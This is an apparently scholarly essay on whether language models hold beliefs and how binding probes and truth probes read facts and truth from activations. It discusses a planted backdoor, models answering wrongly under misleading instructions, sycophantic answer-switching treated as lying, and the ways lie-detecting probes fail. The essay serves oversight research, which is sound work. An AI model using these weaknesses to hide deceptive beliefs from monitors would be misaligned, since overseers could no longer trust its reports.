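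"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" describes a small network, with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, trained to classify 16 propositions such as "dogs have fur" as true or false. A second network was trained on the same propositions plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no unit or group of weights corresponded to the extra proposition. The paper concludes that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as ordinary psychology understands them.

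Andy Clark, among others, replied that states which look mixed at the level of single units may be distinct at a higher level of description. In superposition, for example, two features can share all their neurons and still lie along different directions, and a later layer can respond to one much more than to the other. So the lack of a dedicated unit doesn't show that there is no separate state. But this answers only part of the 1990 argument. Ramsey, Stich and Garon were asking about knowledge stored in weights, whereas autoencoders find directions in activations. Also, a direction for "dog" or "fur" represents a single concept, not the proposition that dogs have fur.

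A philosopher can also deny that beliefs must be separate inner states. On Schwitzgebel's view of belief, the tangled weights of a small network would not count against its having beliefs. That reply gives little help to someone trying to read beliefs from activations, and it does not answer the question about Alice's reasons. A coding agent might delete a log file while representing both that the log is out of date and that it records a failed test. Even a perfect list of the agent's active beliefs would not establish which of them led to the deletion.

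## How networks join concepts into propositions

The argument from overlap assumes that current methods give the same result whether or not a network has joined the concepts they detect. Since 2023, researchers have found signals in language models that mark which concepts go together, and have used them to read simple facts from activations. The signals are clear when a text states two or three facts but less reliable in long lists. It is also disputed whether concepts linked only by such a signal form a proposition.

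### The binding problem

A person who sees a green square next to a blue circle has to register the colours, the shapes, and which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this last task the binding problem. A reader also has to work out who does what in a sentence, since "Alice admires Bob" and "Bob admires Alice" contain the same words.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a challenge to neural networks as models of thought. Anyone who can think that Alice admires Bob can also think that Bob admires Alice. This is easy to explain if thoughts are made of symbols, since the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different places. A network that only activates its units for Alice, admiration and Bob together can't distinguish the two thoughts, because it doesn't record who admires whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network that had places for symbols would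 just be a symbol system running on neurons.

Paul Smolensky showed how to create the places using only vectors. Call Alice and Bob fillers, and give them the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Call admirer and admired roles, and give them (1, 0) and (0, 1) as well. Adding up all four vectors gives (2, 2) for both sentences, so addition loses the difference. Smolensky's tensor product multiplies instead. To bind a filler *f* to a role *r*, it forms a grid of all the products *fᵢrⱼ*, with a row for each number in *f* and a column for each number in *r*. Adding the grids for "Alice as admirer" and "Bob as admired" gives:

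| | Admirer | Admired |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 |

For "Bob admires Alice", the ones and zeros change places. A later layer can recover the admirer by multiplying the grid by the admirer vector. For "Alice admires Bob", this picks out the first column, (1, 0), which is the vector for Alice.

This works for one fact, but if the network added a grid for "Clara admires David", the sum would again not show that Alice is paired with Bob. The network needs another marker to show which fact each filled role belongs to. It could multiply by a third vector, one for each fact, but ten facts with two roles each would then take twenty times as many numbers as a single filler.

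### Tags that pair a name with a country

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) investigates how language models learn to link entities to their attributes, since Smolensky's grids aren't built into them. In the main task, a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. The pairing of Bob with Thailand is new to the model, so it must be represented in the activations rather than the weights.

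They found that each activation was close to a sum of two vectors, one for content and one for what they call a binding ID, a tag that marks which pair the word belongs to:

activation for Alice = *f*(Alice) + *b*(1), activation for France = *g*(France) + *c*(1)

activation for Bob = *f*(Bob) + *b*(2), activation for Thailand = *g*(Thailand) + *c*(2)

The tags *b*(1) and *c*(1) are different vectors, but the model treats the words carrying them as a pair. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's.

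In their main test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags without changing the content. They took 500 samples with varying countries and averaged the difference between the activations for the second and first country. The content differences cancel in the average, which leaves the difference between the tags, *c*(2) − *c*(1). They added this vector to the activation for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. Before the change, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA gave the right city at least 99% of the time. Afterwards it was right at most 3% of the time, because it gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both sets of tags, the two changes cancelled and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

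The tags were also fairly general. In a version of the task with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones they had measured on other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy and tags from one about fruits gave 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from longer biographies gave only 47%. The tags appeared in every sufficiently large model in the two families tested, and swapping them worked better in larger models. But in one question-answering task, the models paired things by a different method, which the researchers call direct binding.

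Two tags also have to be far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one pair's tags close to the other's, accuracy fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A network that needed many tags at once would have to fit them all into the same space while keeping them far enough apart.

### Reading whole facts from activations

By comparing tags, a researcher can pair up concepts that separate probes detect. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used this approach to decode facts such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from Tulu-2-13b, a model with 40 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. The method has three steps.

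1. Four probes check every word's activation for a name, a country, an occupation or a food. Each probe has one direction for each possible value, such as Italy, and picks the direction with the largest dot product. If no dot product passes a threshold, it reports nothing.
2. A similarity score measures how well the tags of two activations match.
3. For each country, occupation or food, the method picks the name with the highest score and outputs the pair as a fact.

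The similarity score was the hard part, because nobody knew which of the 5,120 dimensions contained the tags. Feng and colleagues first moved the two people's tags to their midpoint, which removed the information about who lived where. Then they calculated which pairs of small changes, *x* to a name's activation and *y* to a country's, would raise the probability of the right answer, *F*(*x*, *y*). The matrix of second derivatives ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F* shows which directions in the name's activation match which directions in the country's. Changing activations within the matrix's top 50 dimensions was enough to swap pairings, so the score compares activations only within those dimensions.

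Each test text contained six facts about two people. The researchers trained the probes only on texts from a simple template ("Carol lives in Italy") and tested them on new template texts, short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same kinds of facts, and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. The table shows the share of texts for which all six facts were right. The figure in brackets is a more forgiving score, the number of correct facts divided by the number of different facts in the decoded and true lists combined. A text with five facts right and one wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71.

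| Texts | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stories | 55% (0.90) | 93% (0.98) |
| Spanish stories | 26% (0.78) | 40% (0.78) |
| Templates, misleading instruction | 98% (0.99) | 7% (0.49) |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 55% (0.90) | 4% (0.48) |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 24% (0.76) | 6% (0.51) |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% (0.68) | 0% (0.00) |

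Many of the failures on stories came from probes that missed a single concept. On the Spanish texts, the food probe found the right set of foods only 58% of the time. The method also depended on the tags. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the method's score on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score it would get if it found every concept but assigned them all to the same person.

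The misleading instruction, placed before the text, was "Always answer the opposite". With it, the model rarely got all six facts right, though it still answered many individual questions correctly. The probes' results hardly changed. For the last row, the researchers trained the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish, a simple version of a backdoor that an attacker might plant. The probes did somewhat worse but still recovered most of the facts. Gender stereotypes affected both methods. When a text said that a CEO was a woman, the model sometimes answered that the CEO was a man, and the tags sometimes paired "CEO" with "male", though less often. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias can enter when the model binds concepts as well as when it answers.

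This is the best evidence so far against the claim that methods can't distinguish joined concepts from separate ones. If two texts mention the same people and countries but pair them differently, the probes decode different facts from them even though the lists of active features are the same. But the result is narrower than the name "propositional probes" suggests, because the method doesn't detect the relation. It outputs LivesIn because Italy is a country, and would presumably do the same for "Greg has left Italy". The decoded facts are what the text states, and the method doesn't detect whether the model is treating the text as true, as fiction or as a lie.

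Even in a text about three people, the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. Swapping the same 50 dimensions did switch their countries, so the information was there, but the score was too noisy to use.

### Order, pointers and longer lists

Later work clarifies what the tags contain. Dai and colleagues (2024), whose result *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarises, found that a few dimensions encode the order in which a text mentions things, and that changing them changes which things the model pairs together. This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model still answered correctly after they exchanged the positions of two names. The activations they moved already had their tags, which could still record the original order of mention.

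Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B uses such order marks. In one of their stories, two characters each fill a different container with a different drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character and each container as first or second. It copies the marks for a character and their container into the activation for the drink, which has an order mark of its own. To answer the question, the model copies the relevant marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention then finds the drink with matching marks and copies that drink's order mark to the last token, where it stays for many layers. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this mark to fetch the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrieval steps a lookback. It resembles the use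 of a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of data instead of the data.

One of their interventions shows the difference. In the original story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In another story, with new drinks, it was "tea", the first one. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both questions. At those layers the activation contained "first drink" but not yet any particular drink.

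These stories had two characters and two objects. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. Suppose a text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. A second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, in that order, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what the activation contains:

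- If it contains the position of the queried pair, which is second in the list, the model answers "jam". This is the positional mechanism.
- If it contains the queried name, Ann, the model looks up Ann in the original text and answers "ale". This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer, pie, the model finds pie in the original text and answers "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

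The model needs the reflexive mechanism because attention only works backwards. To answer "Who loves tea?" without it, the model would need information about tea at the word "Tim", but it processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea". So it first has to find a pointer to Tim by some other route. To check that the activation held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied it from a second text whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original. This didn't make the model output "cod", but copying the activation one layer later did.

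With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise there and often corrected the error. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming every answer was equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

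The trouble in the middle likely arises because the points in activation space that stand for later facts lie closer together, so a given amount of noise is more likely to move the activation to a neighbour. Zhou (2026) found this pattern in lists of up to eight facts, in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. Zhou also measured how the activation at the end of a question changes when the question switches from a text's first fact to its second, and averaged this change over many texts. Adding the average to a question about the first of four facts in a new text, with new names and foods, made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the second fact. Across all such switches between the four facts, the method produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen, 54% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model. Adding random directions almost never worked.

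The models counted facts rather than names. In a text where Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, activations for such questions were closer to the pattern for the fact's position than to the pattern for the name's position. This doesn't rule out the lexical mechanism, and Zhou accepts that models also use it in long lists.

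How a model binds concepts also depends on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied on position, which tends to fail in texts longer than those in training, while models trained on images matched content instead. A probe that works because one model numbers its facts might therefore fail on another. Facts that change are even harder to read from activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move between boxes, and found that the final activation in Llama-3.1-70B didn't consistently encode what all the boxes contained. An overseer who read only that activation could miss a fact the model could still work out from earlier words.

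### Is a shared tag enough?

Tsvetkov accepts the evidence for tags but denies that it shows networks forming propositions. On this view, Greg and Italy remain separate representations even when they share a tag, like two files with the same label, and the researcher's probe, not the network, puts them together. Tsvetkov calls this linking by shared tags associative binding. Structural binding would combine the parts into a single representation, for instance by joining the vectors for "Greg", "living in" and "Italy" end to end. Chalmers, by contrast, takes the work of Feng and colleagues as suggestive evidence that networks do bind concepts into a single representation.

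Tsvetkov makes a similar objection to earlier studies that Chalmers cites. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and probes could read the position of the discs from its activations. The network might have represented a square's location and the colour of its disc separately, with only the probe combining them. Tsvetkov argues that even an intervention that changes the network's moves doesn't rule this out, because separate features can both affect the output.

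A defender of tags can reply that the network combines the parts too. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags, the model itself was answering the questions, not the probe, and its answers followed the tags. Databases often store a person's name in one table and their address in another, linked by a shared number, and few people would deny that such a database contains the fact that Greg lives in Italy. On this view, later layers supply all the integration a belief needs when they use the tags to answer correctly. Someone who thinks of propositions as sets of possible worlds has even less reason to insist on a single structured vector.

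Adding vectors can also preserve as much information as joining them end to end. A joined vector is the sum of its parts after each has been moved to its own set of dimensions, so nothing is lost by adding content and tags that already lie in separate dimensions. It matters more whether all parts of the proposition are available in one place, including the relation and who has which role.

Tsvetkov's objection is strong on the relation and the roles. Feng and colleagues always paired a person with something that wasn't a person, so nobody could confuse the resident with the place. If Alice and Bob merely share a tag, that tag doesn't show who admires whom. The tags for names and attributes are different vectors and might also mark roles, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that and leave roles to future work. Zhou studied facts such as "Alice loves Bob". The fact a question concerned and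 which of the fact's two positions it asked about together explained 65–82% of the variation between questions. So models distinguish the two positions, at least when asked about them.

The later findings also make the files analogy less apt, because they involve activations that contain more than a single concept and its label. In the stories about drinks, the activation for one drink contained the marks of its character and container as well as its own. For the lexical mechanism to work, the activation for "tea" must also carry the information that tea goes with Tim.

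To separate the two views, a researcher could run a model on "Alice admires Bob. Clara envies David." and copy the activation at the end of the first sentence to the same place in a run on a text about other people. The researcher would block later tokens from attending to the words of that text's first sentence, then ask who admires Bob, whom Alice admires and whether Bob admires Alice. If the copied activation contains the whole proposition, all the answers should match "Alice admires Bob", and they should reverse when the activation comes from "Bob admires Alice" instead. If the answers match only when the researcher also copies the separate activations for Alice, "admires" and Bob, the model is relying on tagged parts.

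Researchers have already tried something similar at the end of the question. When Zhou copied a whole activation from a question about one text into a question about another, Qwen answered with the second text's fact at the corresponding position in 81% of cases, and rarely with the first text's answer. This result and the failed attempt to transfer "cod" suggest that, just before retrieval, the activation at the end of the question holds an address rather than a complete fact. It is less clear what the activation at the end of the *stated* fact holds, and a single structured representation would most likely be there.

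An overseer could find a correct reading of tagged parts just as useful as a reading of one structured vector. It would need more data, because the parts are spread over several words, and a probe that missed one part could attach the rest to the wrong person. But if the model's later processing uses the tags, the pairing is part of the model's own computation. The overlap argument is still right that nobody has shown this for long texts with many people, arbitrary relations and negation.

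### Facts that come from the weights

All this evidence concerns facts that a text supplies. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish these from facts that a model learned in training and recalls from its weights, such as that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. Their task involves both. The text pairs Bob with Thailand, and the model records that pairing with tags, but it has to recall Bangkok from its weights. Swapping the tags shows how the model connected Bob with Thailand, but not how its weights connect Thailand with Bangkok.

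Applying the binding results to stored facts would require further evidence. When a model recalls a stored fact, it might tag the parts as it does with supplied text, or its weights might turn "capital of Thailand" directly into "Bangkok". One could test this by asking a model about two well-known people, without giving it any text about them, and checking whether swapping the tags swaps its answers. The binding experiments described here didn't do this.

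The gap makes some beliefs harder to read than others. If a model concludes from a strange file name that it is being tested, it has formed that judgment from the conversation, so the mechanisms described here could be involved. If it learned in training that its developer retrains models that refuse requests, that belief is stored in the weights. Binding probes might find the belief once the model recalls it and connects it to the present case, but they can't be used to search for it beforehand.

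## Reading belief with truth probes

The binding experiments recover what a text states, but a model can process a statement without taking it to be true. To detect whether it does, researchers train probes to distinguish the model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. These truth probes often classify simple factual statements almost perfectly. It is harder to say whether they detect belief, because the true and false statements also differ in many other ways.

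### From labelled statements to a score

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a typical procedure:

1. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and labelled each one 1 or 0.
2. They ran the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each statement and saved the activation *h* at the final full stop, the only position that can take in information from the whole sentence.
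3. Using 1,116 of the statements, they fitted a direction *w* so that the score *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with *z* = *w · (h − μ)*, came as close as possible to the labels. Here *μ* is the average activation.
4. They tested the probe on the other 478 statements.

If *z* is 2, the score is 0.88, and if *z* is −2, it is 0.12. Researchers call *w* a truth direction. The test in step 4 is essential because an activation in this model has 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,116 statements, so a probe could separate the training statements even if their labels were random.

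Poulis and colleagues repeated this at every layer and measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0. On the city statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32.

A control experiment shows that this success depends on what the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

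Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why training would produce a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a model that can tell the two kinds of text apart can better predict what comes next. When the team trained a one-layer model on such data, it quickly memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements along a direction. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. If truth directions arise this way, they may partly track whether a text seems reliable, as well as whether the model treats a particular statement as true.

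### Why the word "not" broke early probes

A probe can pass the test in step 4 and still fail on slightly different statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year, using a 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They trained probes on statements about several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a topic left out of training. When that topic was scientific facts, the probes were right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer.

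Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the same probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. They also trained new probes on the affirmative version of every test statement, together with negated statements from the other topic. This training data covered the relevant facts and included many examples of "not", but the new probes reached only 53–60% on negated facts and 57–63% on negated company statements.

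So the original probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, perhaps how closely two terms are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether the sentence is "Beijing is in China", which is true, or "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe that detected only the association would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong.

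### Searching without labels

Supervised probes are also limited because people have to supply the labels. If a model knows something its trainers don't, they can't label it correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), replaces labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

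CCS turns each question into a pair of texts. For "Are cats mammals?", *x*⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and *x*⁻ is the question followed by "No". The method subtracts the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe *p* to minimise the average of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

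over all the pairs. The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one of the scores is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss stays the same if all the scores are swapped, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate, so a CCS probe couldn't do worse than 50% in their tests. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted for any bias towards one option) and 83.7% for supervised probes.

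The most promising result for lie detection came from the model UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have had knowledge that it didn't express. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on its answers, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from imitating the mistakes.

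CCS scores also can't be read as degrees of belief. If a model had credence 0.6 in *x*⁺ and 0.4 in *x*⁻, a probe that output those numbers would have a loss of 0.16, while one that output 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of only 0.0001. Supervised scores needn't match the model's credences either. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a supervised probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they don't represent his opinions.

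### Bananas and Alice

The larger problem with CCS is that its loss isn't specific to truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter *q*, let *b* = 1 if a question has it and *b* = 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs *p*(*x*⁺) = *b* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *b* has a loss of zero, the lowest possible value, because its scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can represent the property, so Farquhar and colleagues investigated those questions with experiments.

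In one experiment, researchers gave the model Chinchilla-70B film reviews paired with the labels "positive" and "negative", and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each review at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods, one that looks for the main axis of variation and one that looks for clusters, could no longer classify the reviews better than chance. The two other methods separated the texts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy, depending on their random starting values.

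*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that a feature shared by both texts in a pair, such as the added word, can still create differences between them. The model might represent "positive" slightly differently after "Banana" than after "Shed", and an unsupervised method can pick up that difference.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose that opinion at random, and the unsupervised methods mostly recovered it. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the first experiment might simply detect whether the word Alice used matches the label that follows.

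Supervised probes trained on the same activations worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. Unsupervised methods failed because they found whatever was most prominent. In Levinstein and Herrmann's test of CCS, which paired statements with their negations, accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, which shows that the probe had mostly learned to detect "not".

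### One truth direction or two

Researchers therefore returned to labeled statements but chose them more carefully. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple true and false statements about facts the models had very likely learned. They trained some probes on both statements and their opposites, so that close association between the words in a statement, for example, would no longer predict its label. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words, in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this is good evidence that the models encode something more general than the subject matter.

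Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to make such probes robust to negation. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One is a general direction *g*, which works for affirmative and negated statements alike. The other is a polarity-sensitive direction *q*, along which truth points one way in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones. Roughly,

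*h* = average + *t g* + *t s q*,

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

This explains the earlier failures. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, where *s* is always 1, learns the sum *g* + *q*. If the two directions are perpendicular, its reading for a true negated statement is |*g*|² − |*q*|². If *q* is longer than *g*, the reading is negative and the probe classifies the statement as false. If the lengths are equal, the reading is zero and the probe performs at chance.

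Poulis and colleagues measured both directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 10%, so the formula predicts reversed readings. Probes trained on affirmative city statements did score close to 0 on the negated ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about a third of the variation. In later layers *g* became the stronger direction, and the same kind of probe worked on negated statements too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that having two directions of similar strength is a stage in the model's processing, not a general fact about how models represent truth.

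The choice of layer can't explain all the failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann read the last layers of their model and still got reversed results. Bao and colleagues think the model itself is responsible. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But a probe can do better than chance and still make many errors. They also read the Llama-3.1-8B models at layers 12 and 13, around the point where the two directions are equally strong, so some of the failures in those models might disappear a few layers later.

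### How far the newer probes generalise

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test so far, covering five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and whether acts are ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

Probes do much worse on tasks that require more steps than the tasks they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these longer lists, close to guessing, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three.

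The wording of a prompt can also affect how well a truth probe works. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, a probe trained on the bare statements did much worse in some layers. An overseer who trained a probe on plain sentences could therefore get poor readings from a model that is following instructions. The truth directions with and without the question were also almost perpendicular, but that alone might not matter much. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. Activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can point in quite different directions and still give nearly the same scores.

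When a probe fails on text unlike its training data, it is hard to tell whether the probe or the model is at fault. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a new probe for each version of a dataset. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96 on the original statements, but scores fell as the text became less probable under the model. Translation lowered scores more than the drop in probability would predict. Negation had almost no effect on the non-linear probe once it had been trained on negated statements.

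Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's knowledge depends on familiar wording. The model's own true-or-false answers got worse even faster than the probes did, which counts against the alternative explanation that the model still knows the facts and the new probes miss them. For the translated statements, machine translation errors may also have made some labels wrong.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found better generalisation in larger models, as did Bao and colleagues. But Haller and colleagues found that non-linear probes lost accuracy fastest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tested, and lost almost none in Gemma-3-4B. The Llama models' own answers became slightly more robust with size, so the steep decline in probe accuracy needn't mean that the larger model's knowledge is less stable. None of these studies included a model with more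 than 70 billion parameters.

### What else agrees with the labels

Even a probe that worked across topics, phrasings, languages and models might not detect what the model takes to be true, because most training statements are like the first two in this table, where truth agrees with three other properties.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | An expert would say it | Likely to be written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
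| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humans have exactly five senses. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Line 412 has a bug that only the model has noticed. | Yes | No | No | No |

A probe trained on the first two kinds of statement could track any of the four properties and get a perfect score. If some labels are mistaken, a probe that tracks the wrong property can even score higher than one that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found the claim that humans have five senses among the "scientific facts" in their training data. If it is labelled true, a probe for "widely believed" fits the labels better than a probe for truth. Their list of properties that a probe could track instead of truth also includes "easily verified online", "socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by most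 Westerners".

Researchers can separate some of these properties by choosing the right statements. Marks and Tegmark used negation to separate truth from likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", their 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. In their statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.85 for affirmative sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of text that stated no facts. These probes classified statements as true or false well where true statements were also likely, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were unlikely. The truth probes generalised better, so they must have detected something beyond likelihood.

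Marks and Tegmark say that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, but other datasets provide some evidence. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, and the non-linear probes that Haller and colleagues trained on it scored at least 0.75 on the unaltered text. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes truth from popular error, though a probe trained on ordinary facts might not use it. Arithmetic provides further evidence, because sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 are hardly a matter of popular opinion. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' probes trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities. That result would be hard to explain if the probes had found a direction for "widely believed", though they could have found one for "what an expert would say".

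Transfer can also be a sign that a probe is tracking something other than belief. Ying and colleagues count it as a success when a probe trained on ordinary facts classifies "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. But a model that knows Frodo is fictional shouldn't believe that he carried anything, though it may read the sentence as a claim about the story. The probe might instead be tracking whether a statement is acceptable to say in context, which would help explain why it also works on ethical behaviour. In their ethical examples, "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true because it describes a good act, even though no one knows whether it happened.

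Another of their datasets tests this more directly. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the dataset labels false statements as honest, because they are what the user asked for, and true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expected should score close to 1. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

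A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have general truth directions alongside more specific ones. However, this probe gave high scores to true statements in most datasets and to *false* statements in the dishonesty dataset, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. A general direction also may not correspond to anything general in the model. If truth about geography lay along one direction and truth about fiction along another, a probe pointing along their sum would work for both. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility, and they found that pushing activations along the general direction made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers.

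They also tested whether probes could detect flattery. They asked the model science questions, then asked them again after the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. Probes trained on other kinds of truth mostly missed these lies. Training for chat seems to make this worse, since probes trained jointly on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on this dataset in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This would be a problem for lie detection if the switched answers were lies, but a model's first answer doesn't settle what it believes after hearing the user's. The model might reasonably change its mind when someone with a doctorate in the subject gives a different answer, and then a probe that scored the new answer as true would be right.

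### Eliciting latent knowledge

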